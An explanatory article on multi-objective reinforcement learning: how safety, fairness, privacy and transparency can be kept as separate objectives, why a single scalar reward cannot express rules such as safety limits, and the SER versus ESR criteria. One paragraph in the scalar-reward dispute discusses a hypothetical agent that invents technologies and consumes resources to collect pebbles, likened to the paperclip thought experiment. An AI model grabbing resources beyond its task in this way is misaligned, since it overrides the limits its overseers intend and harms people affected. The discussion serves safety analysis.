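# Safety, fairness, privacy and transparency as multiple objectives in reinforcement learning

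## Rewards, objectives and the four requirements

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward, without being shown the right ones. The reward is a number that a designer assigns to events, such as plus one for winning a game or minus ten for dropping a parcel. Engineers have applied the method to board games, robot control, energy storage and self-driving cars.

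People who deploy a reinforcement learning agent usually want it to be safe, treat people fairly, protect private information and act in ways that someone can follow and check, as well as earn a high reward. Safety, fairness, privacy and transparency are *requirements*, meaning demands stated in ordinary language that have not yet been expressed mathematically. Multi-objective reinforcement learning keeps several rewards separate and combines them with an explicit rule, instead of adding them up before training, as is usual.

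### States, actions and returns

In an invented example, an agent draws up the monthly rota for a hospital's nurses. At each step the agent observes the *state*, which consists of the shifts still open, the nurses available and the number of nights each nurse has already worked. It then takes an *action* by assigning one nurse to one shift or leaving the shift empty. The state changes, partly because of the action and partly by chance, since nurses fall ill and admissions rise. The agent receives a reward, and the next step begins. Each *episode* covers one month.

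An agent's *policy* is the rule it uses to choose an action in each state. With a deterministic policy, the agent always takes the same action in the same state, while with a stochastic policy, it draws an action at random according to the probabilities the policy assigns.

Mathematicians call this set-up a *Markov decision process*. It consists of the possible states and actions, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, a reward function, a probability for each starting state and a discount factor. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on what came before. The state therefore has to include the tally of nights. Without it, the agent might be unable to tell a month in which one nurse had worked every night so far from one in which everyone had taken turns.

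The *return* is the sum of the rewards in one episode. Designers usually discount it, so that later rewards count for less:

$$G = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$$

Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, rewards of 1, 0 and 10 in three successive steps give a return of $1 + 0 + 8.1 = 9.1$. An episode that is sure to end, such as a month, doesn't need a discount, and the rota numbers below are undiscounted.

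The same policy's return varies by chance from month to month. The *value* of a policy is its expected return, roughly the average over very many months, and ordinary reinforcement learning searches for the policy with the highest value. With a single reward, the goal is clear because, for any two policies, either one has a higher value or their values are equal.

The target is clear only if the goal can be expressed as one number. Richard Sutton, a founder of the field, conjectured that every goal amounts to maximising the expected total of a single reward signal. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, by Bowling, Martin and colleagues, sets out to specify the conditions a goal must meet for this conjecture to hold.

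### From one number to several

Suppose the hospital tracks two *objectives* (quantities that training pushes up or down), staffing and how evenly night shifts are shared. At every step, the agent receives a *vector reward*, with one number per objective. For staffing, it gets 1 for each filled shift. For evenness, it gets −1 when an action widens the gap between the nurses with the most and fewest nights by one night, and +1 when it narrows the gap by one. Giving a night shift to the nurse who already has the most nights therefore earns (1, −1). Over the month, these rewards add up to the number of filled shifts and minus the final gap, so a month with 96 filled shifts and a gap of two nights has the return (96, −2).

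*A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) defines a multi-objective Markov decision process as an ordinary Markov decision process whose reward function returns a vector of two or more numbers. The value of a policy is then also a vector, so policies no longer have a definite order.

Here are three policies for a month with 100 shifts to fill, each with its average result and its score under three rules.

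| Policy | Value vector (shifts filled, minus the gap) | Weights 0.5 and 0.5 | Weights 0.8 and 0.2 | Shifts filled minus the square of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (100, −8) | 46 | 78.4 | 36 |
| B | (96, −2) | 47 | 76.4 | 92 |
| C | (95, −5) | 45 | 75 | 70 |

Policy B fills more shifts than C and spreads the nights more evenly, so anyone who cares only about these two objectives can drop C. Hayes and colleagues say that one policy dominates another when it is at least as good on every objective and strictly better on at least one. A policy is *Pareto-optimal* when no other policy dominates it. If A, B and C are the only candidates, A and B are both Pareto-optimal, because A fills four more shifts than B, but B has a gap of two nights, compared with eight for A. To choose between them, somebody has to decide how much a filled shift matters compared with a fair share of nights, because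 the vectors don't include that information.

A *utility function* expresses such a view as a rule that turns the vector into one score. The simplest is the *weighted sum*, which multiplies each number by a fixed weight and adds the results. Hayes and colleagues take the weights to be positive and to sum to 1. With equal weights, B beats A by 47 to 46, but with a weight of 0.8 on staffing, A wins by 78.4 to 76.4. The two tie at 56.8 when the staffing weight is 0.6, a threshold that has no special meaning for the hospital. A ward manager who asks for slightly more weight on staffing may see no change, or may see the choice switch from B to A and the gap between the luckiest and unluckiest nurse grow fourfold.

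Utility functions need not be linear. The last column of the table subtracts the square of the gap from the number of filled shifts. Under this rule, widening the gap from one night to two costs 3 points, and widening it from seven to eight costs 15. A manager who thinks that a badly skewed rota is much worse than a slightly uneven one might well prefer it, and it puts B far ahead. A weighted sum charges the same for every extra night, however skewed the rota already is. (The non-linear rule has a price of its own: it sits badly with learning methods that rely on adding up rewards one step at a time.)

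### The four requirements

All four requirements appear in the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), the work of a High-Level Expert Group that the Commission had appointed. The group published a first draft in December 2018, received more than 500 comments on it, and presented the guidelines in April 2019. In its view trustworthy AI is lawful, ethical and robust, and it names seven requirements that a system should meet:

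- human agency and oversight
- technical robustness and safety
- privacy and data governance
- transparency
- diversity, non-discrimination and fairness
- societal and environmental well-being
- accountability

*Safety* ordinarily means that the system does not cause serious harm, even when something goes wrong. The expert group's heading is broader and includes security, accuracy, reliability, reproducibility and a fallback plan. For the rota agent, safety means keeping the wards staffed. The number of filled shifts is a rather crude measure of this, because a ward with no nurse at three in the morning is dangerous even if every other shift that month is filled.

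*Fairness* means that burdens and benefits do not fall on some people rather than others without good reason. The expert group stresses avoiding unfair bias, giving people with disabilities access, and involving those whom the system affects. The rota agent should share the night shifts evenly. The gap in the table captures only part of this, because two nurses with equal tallies may still carry unequal burdens if one always gets the Saturday nights.

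*Privacy* means that the system does not reveal what people are entitled to keep to themselves. The expert group also includes the quality and integrity of the data and rules about who may access it. The rota must not reveal who is ill, which is difficult because everyone on the ward can read it. If a nurse stops working night shifts for six weeks, colleagues will draw conclusions about her health even if her medical file is locked away.

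*Transparency* means that people can find out how and why a decision was made. The expert group wants systems to be traceable, explanations to suit the people who receive them, and people to be told when they are dealing with an AI system. For example, a nurse scheduled to work on Christmas Eve should be able to learn why, although the explanation may sometimes reveal a colleague's illness.

Of the three remaining headings, oversight and accountability mainly concern the organisation around the agent: who can step in, who answers for a mistake, and how an injured party gets redress. These are hard to express as numbers in a reward. Environmental well-being is easier to express that way, and power companies already measure emissions, so the line between the four requirements and the rest is a little arbitrary. However, researchers have most often tried to turn these four into objectives an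 agent could optimise or limits it must respect.

### Why keep them apart?

The expert group's list does not specify how much of one requirement to trade for another. In *Multi-Objective Decision Making for Trustworthy AI*, a position paper for a workshop in July 2021, Mannion, Heintz and colleagues argue that the requirements are in essence incommensurable, meaning that they have no common unit of measurement. They conclude that an explicitly multi-objective approach is the correct way to make AI systems trustworthy.

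Mannion and colleagues argue that the requirements often conflict with each other and with the main task, and that the right compromise can differ from case to case. For example, a designer may have to give up some accuracy to get a system that people can understand. They conclude that an agent's results should go into a vector that includes the trustworthiness requirements alongside the primary goals. For a power company, the vector might hold fuel cost, emissions, noise and safety. If one agent is better on every count, it is the better choice. If one has lower fuel costs but makes more noise than another, the designer or the user has to choose between them, and a utility function can record the choice. Mannion and colleagues also expect a vector that people can read to make both the problem and the solution easier to understand and oversee.

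Mannion and colleagues draw their best support for the premise from the practice of writing rewards. An agent that trades shares has a natural reward in dollars of profit, but there is no natural penalty for a self-driving car that hits a bollard. The designer could choose −10, −100 or −1,000,000, and they point out that nothing justifies one figure over another, although the choice can change what the agent learns. The rota example has a milder form of this problem. If the hospital counted staffing in hours rather than eight-hour shifts, policies A and B would score 800 and 768 on that objective instead of 100 and 96. Equal weights would then favour A, even though nobody's priorities had changed.

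Mannion and colleagues suggest getting round this by separating what happened from how bad it was. The agent would receive a 1 when a given event occurs, such as a ward on the rota falling below its minimum, and a 0 when it does not. A utility function, which people could settle by an independent process, would specify how desirable each event is. Someone would still have to make an arbitrary choice about how much each event matters, but other people could see that choice and argue about it.

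Mannion and colleagues need only claim that nobody has an exchange rate between the objectives that all concerned would accept before seeing the options. That seems right for most of what the rota agent has to balance. Taken literally, incommensurability would mean that staffing and evenness could not be compared at all, so no utility function could rank A against B and the hospital could never justify a choice between them. Mannion and colleagues plainly do not believe that, since they offer utility functions as the remedy and present the weighted sum as the canonical example. The weaker claim shifts the argument towards who should compare the objectives, and when. Hayes and colleagues make the same point with the example of a water reservoir, where an engineer who writes a single reward has to guess the preferences of the government that is supposed to decide.

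Even the weaker claim does not always hold. Hayes and colleagues note that when all the objectives are goods traded on an open market, their prices serve as weights and a weighted sum is typically the right utility function. Many hospitals similarly put a price on night shifts by paying extra for them, though perhaps not on the feeling that a colleague always gets the better deal, and there is no market price for letting a ward find out that someone has cancer.

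The argument also assumes that each requirement can be an entry in the vector. This seems reasonable for staffing and night shifts, which anyone can count from the finished rota. For privacy, the agent's actions determine what colleagues can infer from the rota, but the hospital may also have trained the agent on years of sick-leave records, and the risk from those records depends on how closely training followed any one person's file. Training that blurs the records with random noise and training that uses them raw could, by luck, produce the same policy and so receive the same rewards for the rota. Transparency has a similar problem, because a page of written rules and a neural network might produce identical rotas with identical returns, yet the nurse given the Christmas Eve shift could understand only the rules. Before choosing weights, designers therefore need to decide whether each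 of the four requirements is a property of what the policy achieves, how the agent learned it, or how well people can understand it.

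## What a single reward function cannot express

A designer who builds a requirement such as avoiding accidents into an ordinary reward has to put a number on it, and that number can change the agent's behaviour a great deal. If the self-driving car in the bollard example earns one point for every minute it saves and loses 10 points for a collision, an agent that maximises expected return will take a shortcut that saves a minute whenever the added chance of a collision is below one in ten. With a penalty of 100 points, the threshold falls to one in a hundred, and with 1,000,000 points, to one in a million. A penalty of 10 amounts to accepting one collision for every ten minutes saved, which nobody would write into a specification, but a penalty of 1,000,000 may stop the car from driving at all.

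Adding up the reward terms also loses information. A return of 40 could come from a trip that saved 40 minutes without incident, or from one that saved 50 minutes but incurred a penalty of 10 for hitting a bollard. Mannion and colleagues argue that an agent that receives only the total can hardly tell which part of its behaviour produced which term. Developers can log the terms separately, but the agent still estimates future reward as a single number.

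*Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) studies agents that search for information before they answer a question. The reward is a score for the answer plus 0.25 times a score for progress in finding the right material, with both scores between 0 and 1. A perfect answer therefore always earns more than a worthless one, but the bonus can reverse the order of closer answers. For example, an answer worth 0.6 with no retrieval progress gets 0.6, while an answer worth 0.5 with full progress gets 0.75. The team applied several coefficients to 3,840 saved attempts, measured how often the ranking of two attempts flipped, and used the results to help choose the scale of the bonus. Such a check can find a tolerable coefficient, but for some goals no coefficient gives the order that the designer wants.

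### When weights are the only option

*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows which goals a designer can express with one reward. The rewards it considers are scalar (one number per step) and Markovian, meaning that the number depends only on the current state and action.

They define a *task* as an ordering of all policies from worst to best, including policies that choose at random. The reward has to rank imperfect policies correctly, not just the best one, because the learner moves among imperfect policies and seldom finds the best in a complex environment, such as a robotics problem.

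With several objectives, a ranking rule takes the expected returns $J_1, \dots, J_k$ of each policy and puts the policies in order. A single reward expresses the task if it produces the same order in the same environment with the same discount factor. Skalse and Abate prove, as their Theorem 1, that if any Markovian reward does this, then a weighted sum of the original rewards also does:

$$R(s,a) = w_1 R_1(s,a) + \dots + w_k R_k(s,a)$$

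Here $s$ is the state, $a$ is the action, and the weights may be any real numbers, including negative ones. If no weights work, no other Markovian reward will work either, so the designer can stop looking for one.

The proof uses the expected number of times that a policy chooses each action in each state, with later choices counting for less. For the hospital rota, one of these counts might be how often the agent gives a night shift to the nurse who already has the most. For any reward function, the policy's expected return is the sum of these counts, each multiplied by the reward for that state and action.

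Suppose that a reward $R$ reproduces a ranking rule that depends only on $J_1, \dots, J_k$. Two policies that tie on all $k$ objectives must then tie under $R$. Starting from a policy that gives every action a positive probability in every state, one can shift the counts slightly in any direction the environment allows. Every shift that leaves $J_1, \dots, J_k$ unchanged must also leave the return under $R$ unchanged. By linear algebra, that return is a weighted sum of $J_1, \dots, J_k$, plus a constant that doesn't affect the ranking.

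Theorem 1 closely resembles a 1955 result by the economist John Harsanyi. He considered a group whose members each have a utility function over the same outcomes. He showed that if the group also maximises the expected value of some utility function, and is indifferent between two gambles whenever every member is, then the group's utility is a weighted sum of the members' utilities. In Theorem 1, objectives take the place of members. Harsanyi assumed a finite list of outcomes and considered every possible gamble over them, but an agent may face infinitely many possible histories, and its policies can produce only some of the gambles. Skalse and Abate note that Harsanyi's theorem can fail under those conditions, so the reinforcement learning version needed its own proof.

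Theorem 1 implies that a single reward function cannot express several rules that people might well want for safety or fairness. Skalse and Abate work through four of them, and each has exceptions.

| Rule for ranking policies | When one Markovian reward can express it |
|---|---|
| Priority order: compare the first objective, and use the next only to break ties | Only if all objectives that distinguish between policies rank them in the same order or in exact reverse |
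| Worst case: judge a policy by its lowest expected return on any objective | Only if one objective is never higher than any other, whatever the policy |
| Threshold count: count how many objectives reach their thresholds | Only if no threshold separates one policy from another |
| Constraint: raise the first objective to a limit, then rank by the second | Only if both objectives rank all policies alike, no policy exceeds the limit, or every policy meets it |

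In the exceptions, the rule has no effect. For instance, if every policy is safe enough, a safety limit excludes none of them, and the choice between policies depends only on the second objective.

The worst-case rule is the easiest way to see why weights fail. Suppose the agent repeatedly chooses between an action that gives a point on objective 1 and one that gives a point on objective 2. If it always makes the same choice, one objective stays at zero. If it tosses a fair coin each time, both objectives get half the points on average, so the worst-case rule ranks the coin-tossing policy above the other two. Under a single reward, the coin-tossing policy's value is the average of the other two policies' values, so it can't be higher than both.

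### Four policies and a safety limit

Suppose a factory owner is comparing four policies for a robot. Safety is the share of shifts without an accident, and output is the average number of pallets per hour. The owner requires safety of at least 0.90, prefers more output among policies that meet this limit, and ranks any policy that misses it below all those that meet it. The owner therefore ranks the policies A, B, C, D. The last three columns show the score (safety plus a multiple of output) for three choices of the multiple.

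| Policy | Safety | Output | Multiple 0.07 | Multiple 0.09 | Multiple 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 6 | 1.320 | 1.440 | 3.90 |
| B | 0.95 | 5 | 1.300 | 1.400 | 3.45 |
| C | 0.99 | 4.9 | 1.333 | 1.431 | 3.44 |
| D | 0.80 | 7 | 1.290 | 1.430 | 4.30 |

Policy B produces 0.1 more than C and is 0.04 less safe. To rank B above C, the output weight has to exceed 0.4 times the safety weight. Policy D produces 2 more than B and is 0.15 less safe, so to rank B above D, the output weight has to stay below 0.075 times the safety weight. No number is both above 0.4 and below 0.075. (A negative weight on safety can satisfy both comparisons, but it then ranks B above A.)

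With a multiple of 0.09, A correctly ranks first, but the unsafe D ranks above the safe B. If training finds A, the owner may never notice the error. But if the learner has found only B and then finds D, it will switch to the unsafe policy, and its training score will rise. A ranks first only for multiples between about 0.082 and 0.1. To find that range, the owner needs to know roughly what the four policies achieve, but the training was meant to provide that information.

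### Asking the reward to do less

One could reply that the owner only wants policy A and doesn't need to rank the others. A reward can make any single policy the best, provided the policy depends only on the current state and involves no chance, by giving 0 for the action the policy would take and −1 for any other. Skalse and Abate prove this in an appendix and call the question "rather trivial" when a task is defined as a single policy. Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Reward is enough*, likewise grant that a designer can in principle induce any behaviour by choosing a suitable reward. However, to write such a reward, the designer must already know what the policy does in every state, which leaves the agent little to learn.

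The reply still has some force, because ordering all policies exactly is a demanding requirement. The factory owner hardly cares whether the reward ranks two dreadful policies correctly. Skalse and Abate have shown that a weighted sum can't reproduce the owner's ranking exactly, but it might still be a decent approximation. Theorem 1 doesn't show how much a well-chosen weighted sum would lose compared with the rule it replaces, and Skalse and Abate leave open whether that loss can be bounded.

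*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) considers less demanding tasks. In its setup, Alice has a task in mind and can convey it to Bob, a learning agent, only through a reward. She can specify the task as a set of acceptable policies, a partial ordering of policies, or a partial ordering of trajectories (sequences of states and actions), where a partial ordering may leave some pairs unranked. For each of these three types, the team found combinations of task and environment for which no Markovian reward can express the task.

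One of their examples is the instruction "always move in the same direction" on a grid where the state records only the agent's position. Four policies are acceptable: always left, always right, always up and always down. If all four are optimal, every direction is an optimal choice at every position where the policies differ, so a policy that goes left at one position and up at another is also optimal. A smaller example has two states with two actions in each, and Alice wants Bob to use each action in exactly one state. Any reward that makes both acceptable policies optimal also makes it optimal to use the same action in both states.

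A Markovian reward cannot express either task because it scores each choice separately, while the right choice in one state depends on the choice in another. Neither example involves competing objectives, and splitting the reward into several Markovian components would not by itself capture the dependence between choices.

To see how often no reward function matches a set of acceptable policies, Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets for each setting they tried, mostly in environments with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some sets had no matching reward, and the share with a matching reward fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. More sets had a matching reward when it only had to rank every acceptable policy above every unacceptable one, instead of making all the acceptable ones tie for first place. The failures are therefore not confined to contrived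 cases, though random sets in tiny environments are weak evidence about the tasks that a hospital or factory would choose.

Abel and colleagues also provide an efficient algorithm that either constructs a suitable reward or determines that none exists. It calculates how often each acceptable policy visits each state, does the same for every policy that differs from an acceptable one by a single action, and searches for rewards under which the acceptable policies score higher. They tested it on a grid with a goal, a fire and a 35% chance that the agent slips sideways. The two acceptable policies were extremely cautious. Next to the fire, they chose moves that could not lead into it and relied on slips to make progress. With the constructed reward, a standard learning method soon matched one of these policies. With the usual reward of +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, it ended up slightly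 short of a match.

Alice has to know the environment in detail to do this, and her reward may not work in another one. Abel and colleagues prove that a task can have a suitable reward in each of two environments but no single reward that suits both. A reward that works in a simulator may therefore fail in the factory that the simulator imitates.

Skalse and Abate find a related limit for instructions about what an agent *could* do, such as "always be able to return to the start". In a known environment, a designer can list the states from which the agent cannot return and penalise it for entering them. But no ordinary reward expresses such an instruction in every environment, unless the instruction does not really depend on how the environment works. A vector of ordinary rewards does not help, because each component has the same limitation. Skalse and Abate sketch an agent that separately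 learns how well it could return from each state and uses that estimate in its reward, but they did not build or test one.

### What memory can repair

Some of these failures disappear when the state holds more information. For example, "always move in the same direction" becomes easy to reward once the state includes the direction of the agent's last move, because the designer can penalise a change of direction.

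Memory also explains an apparent contradiction about risk. Silver and colleagues state that a scalar reward can represent risk-averse preferences. Skalse and Abate prove that if two Markovian rewards rank all conceivable trajectories the same way, their returns can differ only in scale and by an added constant, at least for discount factors of 0.5 or more.

Suppose an agent can have a return of 5 for certain or a fifty-fifty chance of 11 or nothing. The gamble is worth 5.5 on average, so an ordinary agent takes it. A cautious owner might value each outcome at its square root, which makes the certain 5 worth 2.24 and the gamble 1.66 on average. By the theorem, no Markovian reward has a return that always equals the square root of another reward's return.

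The designer can get around this by recording the agent's total so far in the state (the next section explains such *augmented states*). At each step the agent then receives the increase in the square root of its total. Six more points give it a reward of 2.45 if it had none before, but only 1.08 if it already had 5. Skalse and Abate note an exception for environments shaped like a tree, where only one path leads to each state. A state that records the whole history turns any environment into a tree. Because Silver and colleagues let the environment generate rewards from the entire history, their claim about risk does not contradict the theorem.

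However, rewards based on whole histories are hard to learn because the number of possible histories grows very quickly with their length. This is partly why Abel and colleagues restrict themselves to Markovian rewards.

Memory doesn't help with the factory's safety limit, because 0.90 is a rate over many shifts and not something that happens within any one shift. Suppose the robot draws lots at the start of each shift and follows C with probability 0.6 and D with probability 0.4. Its safety is then 0.914 and its output 5.74. By the owner's rule this mixture is better than C alone, since it meets the limit and produces more. Now give every possible shift a score, using as much of the shift's history as you like. The mixture's expected score is 0.6 times that of C plus 0.4 times that of D, so it can be higher than C's only if D's is higher than C's as well. The owner ranks D below C. No single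 reward can reproduce the owner's order, with or without memory of the shift. (If an episode covered a year of shifts, the reward could depend on that year's actual accident rate. That is a different rule, though perhaps one the owner would like better.)

### Is it one score in the end?

It is partly right to say that multi-objective reinforcement learning is only ordinary reinforcement learning with a complicated goal, since the owner's rule still gives each policy a single place in the order. *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) observes that the main ways of handling several rewards optimise one scalar objective built from them.

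The difference is when the numbers are combined. Ordinary methods need rewards at every step that add up to the score. In the rota example from the previous section, suppose eight assignments each widen the gap between nurses by one night. Squaring the penalty of 1 at each step and adding the results gives 8, but squaring the gap at the end of the month gives 64. For this reason, Mannion and colleagues warn against applying a non-linear utility function to the rewards before they reach the agent, and prefer to pass the agent the whole vector. Skalse and Abate suggest that when the score is a smooth function of the expected returns, an agent could estimate each return separately and adjust its policy in the direction that raises the score. The agent would then be maximising one score even though no single reward adds up to it.

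A priority order may not even have a single score. If two objectives can take any value between 0 and 1, no assignment of one number to each pair preserves the order, as Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, recall. (For a short list such as A to D, anyone can write down 4, 3, 2, 1.) They approach the matter through expected utility theory, in which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that a person's preferences over gambles follow the expected value of one utility number if and only if they satisfy four conditions:

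- **Completeness:** the person can compare any two gambles.
- **Transitivity:** someone who finds $p$ at least as good as $q$, and $q$ at least as good as $r$, finds $p$ at least as good as $r$.
- **Independence:** mixing two gambles with a third, in the same proportions, doesn't change which of the two is better.
- **Continuity:** if $q$ lies between $p$ and $r$, some mixture of $p$ and $r$ is exactly as good as $q$.

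In 1954 Melvin Hausner showed that, without continuity, the remaining conditions lead to vectors of utilities compared in order of priority. Shakerinava and colleagues add an axiom they call Safety First: one outcome is so bad that any chance of it makes a gamble worse than every safe gamble. This axiom conflicts with continuity. If safe gamble $p$ is better than safe gamble $q$, then mixing $p$ with even the slightest chance of catastrophe makes it worse than $q$, so no mixture of $p$ and the catastrophe is exactly as good as $q$, as continuity requires. A pair of numbers compared in order of priority can represent these preferences, but a scalar utility can't.

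The factory owner ranks D below C but prefers the mixture of C and D to C, which violates the independence condition. A defender of the single reward could therefore call the safety limit irrational and tell the owner to set a penalty for accidents instead. That reply has some merit, because a strict limit gives odd results near the threshold. A policy with a safety of 0.8999 loses to one with 0.90 even if it produces a hundred times as much.

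In favor of a limit, an inspector can check it, and the law may impose one regardless of what the owner thinks an accident costs. A priority order satisfies independence and violates only continuity, but it is stricter than a limit. With safety first, the four policies rank C, B, A, D, and output never affects the ranking because no two policies are equally safe.

### The dispute over scalar reward

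Silver and colleagues hypothesise that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving to maximise reward. For example, a squirrel that minimises its hunger needs to recognise good nuts, remember where it hid them and keep other squirrels from stealing them. AlphaZero received +1 for a win at Go and −1 for a loss, and from that alone it found new openings and learned to balance attack and defence. In a footnote, Silver and colleagues distinguish their hypothesis from the older conjecture that a reward can represent every goal.

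Silver and colleagues had written that a scalar reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives, and had treated multi-objective learning as a special case that a general method would cover. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) replied in *Scalar reward is not enough* that intelligent agents need vector rewards. They argued that the vector case is the general one. A scalar is a vector with one entry, so a method for vectors also handles scalars, while a method for scalars can't handle every use of a vector. Vamplew and colleagues are right about the mathematics, and Theorem 1 later made the point precise. But their point is about goals, so it doesn't settle Silver and colleagues' hypothesis, which is about abilities. A squirrel could acquire all its skills from one reward even if no single reward could express a safety limit.

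Vamplew and colleagues' evidence from biology is mixed. They point out that animals pursue food, water, social contact and relief from pain, and that the brain values food more as hunger rises. This change in value doesn't require a second reward, because hunger is part of the animal's state and a single reward can be higher for food when the animal is hungry. Their remark that pain needs an immediate response while hunger can wait is more promising, since it could mean that the two have different discount factors. Skalse and Abate cite a result by Pitis and colleagues that adding up rewards with different discount factors can require a policy that depends on more than the current state, which a single Markovian reward can't always express.

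Vamplew and colleagues concede that an agent with one external reward might develop several internal ones, much as evolution produced animals with many drives while selecting only for reproduction. They think designing the objectives explicitly is more practical than waiting for an agent to develop them on its own.

Vamplew and colleagues also worry about safety. Silver and colleagues describe an agent that earns +1 for each round pebble it collects and ends up inventing technologies and founding a corporation to get more. Vamplew and colleagues compare this agent to a thought experiment in which a superintelligent machine consumes all available resources to make paperclips. The danger is real, but a second objective removes it only if that objective covers what the agent would otherwise destroy. An agent that maximised pebbles and saved electricity could still dig up every beach. Vamplew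 and colleagues accept that several objectives would not guarantee control over a superhuman system.

Their most practical argument is that priorities can change. If the factory owner raises the safety limit from 0.90 to 0.95, an agent that has learned the safety and output of many policies can switch from A to B almost at once. An agent that has seen only a weighted total doesn't know how safe each policy was, and has to learn again. The advantage depends on what the agent explored under the old limit. If it never tried anything safer than A, it won't know that B exists, even if it recorded safety and output separately.

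## How multi-objective reinforcement learning finds and ranks compromises

An agent can switch immediately to a different compromise only if it has already learned that compromise, so Hayes and colleagues recommend planning for this before training. The designer specifies a vector reward, collects whatever the user can say about her utility function, and decides which kinds of policy are acceptable, for example whether the agent may act at random. These choices and preferences determine how many policies the agent has to learn, and the designer then picks an algorithm. If training produces several policies, the user selects one.

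### One policy or several

*Single-policy* learning suits a user who knows her utility function and doesn't expect it to change, such as a commuter with a fixed budget who always has to arrive by nine. *Multi-policy* learning suits a user who can't yet state her preferences or may change them. In that case, the agent learns a *coverage set*, which contains a best policy for every utility function the user might have.

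The size of that set depends on what the designer already knows. If the factory owner will choose by a safety limit but hasn't fixed the limit, she needs all four policies from the previous section, because each ranks first for some limit between 0.80 and 0.99. If she will choose by a weighted sum with positive weights, she can drop policy B, which never ranks first whatever the weights. In *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Siddique, Li and Cao (2025) similarly argue for learning a set of fair policies, because methods that learn one fair policy for one user's preferences fail to generalise to other users.

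Selection is easy when the set is small, since the user can compare the results in a table. For a large set, Hayes and colleagues describe a method in which the user picks the result she prefers from each of several pairs, and her choices are used to fit a statistical model of her utility function. Seeing the results can also reveal that the objectives need to change. In one of their examples, a city trains an agent to control traffic with total pollution as an objective, and the map of results shows high pollution around a school. The city has to split the objective in two and train again.

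### Averaging first or scoring first

Suppose an agent assigns delivery jobs to two workers, and each episode lasts one week. The return is a vector of the two workers' bonuses, in hundreds of euros. Policy A gives all the well-paid jobs to the first worker and earns (4, 0). Policy B gives them all to the second and earns (0, 4). Policy C splits every job between the two, which wastes time, and earns (1.5, 1.5).

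No positive weights make C the best of the three. With weight $w$ on the first worker and $1-w$ on the second, A scores $4w$, B scores $4(1-w)$ and C always scores 1.5. One of the two weights is at least 0.5, so A or B scores at least 2. Yet C is Pareto-optimal among these three policies, and many people would choose it.

An employer who cares most about the worse-off worker might use the minimum as her utility function, so that (4, 0) scores 0 and (1.5, 1.5) scores 1.5. Suppose a fourth policy tosses a fair coin every Monday and follows A for the week if it lands heads and B if it lands tails. Each worker gets 2 on average, but every week one of them gets nothing. This policy is better than C if the employer applies the minimum to the workers' long-run averages, and worse if she applies it to each week's results and then averages the scores.

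| Policy | Average return | Minimum of the average | Average of the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (4, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| B | (0, 4) | 0 | 0 |
| C | (1.5, 1.5) | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Coin toss between A and B | (2, 2) | 2 | 0 |

The third column uses the *utility of the average*, which the literature calls scalarised expected returns, or SER. It averages the vector returns over episodes and then applies the utility function. The last column uses the *average of the utility*, called expected scalarised returns, or ESR, which scores each episode and then averages the scores. With $G$ for the vector return of one episode, $u$ for the utility function and $\mathbb{E}$ for the average over episodes, the two criteria are:

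$$\text{SER} = u(\mathbb{E}[G]) \qquad\qquad \text{ESR} = \mathbb{E}[u(G)]$$

For a weighted sum, averaging before or after scalarising gives the same result. For the minimum, SER is never lower than ESR, because averaging first lets each worker's good weeks make up for their bad ones. A policy can therefore have a high SER even if every episode goes badly for one of the workers.

### Which criterion suits which requirement

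Hayes and colleagues recommend SER when the user cares about results over many runs of the policy, and ESR when each run has to be acceptable on its own. A commuter with a relaxed employer can make up for a late morning by coming early the next day, but a commuter whose employer fines every late arrival can't.

For fairness, the answer depends on whether the same people take part in every episode and how long they can wait. Two workers who stay in the job for years might accept the coin toss, which pays each of them a third more than C in the long run. A worker whose rent is due every month might not, since in one month out of eight all four tosses go the same way and one worker earns nothing. SER is hard to defend when each episode involves different people, as when a hospital treats a new patient, because a patient who gets nothing has no later toss to make up for it.

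A safety requirement can take either form. The factory's limit of 0.90 applies to an average, but a reservoir needs a safe water level every year. Suppose its operator scores the level by how close it is to the ideal. A policy that floods the valley in half of all years and dries it out in the other half could have a perfect average level, and would then score very well under SER. ESR scores each year separately, so the floods and droughts would both lower the policy's score. In *Distributional Pareto-Optimal Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2023) similarly criticize methods that consider only expected returns. They argue that users may care about the whole distribution of outcomes, for example in autonomous driving.

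Transparency and privacy mostly concern individual episodes. A nurse who asks why she is working on Christmas Eve wants an explanation of that shift, and if this month's rota reveals her illness, keeping it private next month doesn't undo the disclosure. ESR suits these objectives better than SER, but it needs a score for each episode, and such a score is hard to define for privacy. How much a rota reveals depends on what the agent would have done if the nurse had been well, and that month's rewards don't include this information.

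Hayes and colleagues wrote in 2021 that most work on multi-objective reinforcement learning used SER and that researchers had badly neglected ESR. If that is still true, a designer who picks a standard algorithm may get SER without choosing it.

### What randomising does to the weights

Lu, Herman and Yu (2023), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, proved that the set of average returns an agent can achieve is *convex* if the policy may choose its actions at random. This means that if the agent can achieve two vectors of average returns, it can also achieve every point on the straight line between them. They assume a finite number of states and actions and an endless, discounted stream of rewards. Researchers had believed for more than a decade that the set has dents that no weights can reach, and textbooks often say that weighted sums miss good compromises, as the three-policy example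 seems to show.

One of their two proofs uses the visit counts from the previous section, which record how often a policy takes each action in each state. For any two policies, there is a third whose counts lie exactly halfway between theirs. Returns are sums of counts times rewards, so the third policy's returns also lie halfway between those of the other two. This policy can randomise afresh in each state, without memory, rather than picking one of the two policies at random at the start and following it throughout. *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?* (2024) adds that the set of achievable returns is a flat-sided solid, and that deterministic policies reach all its corners.

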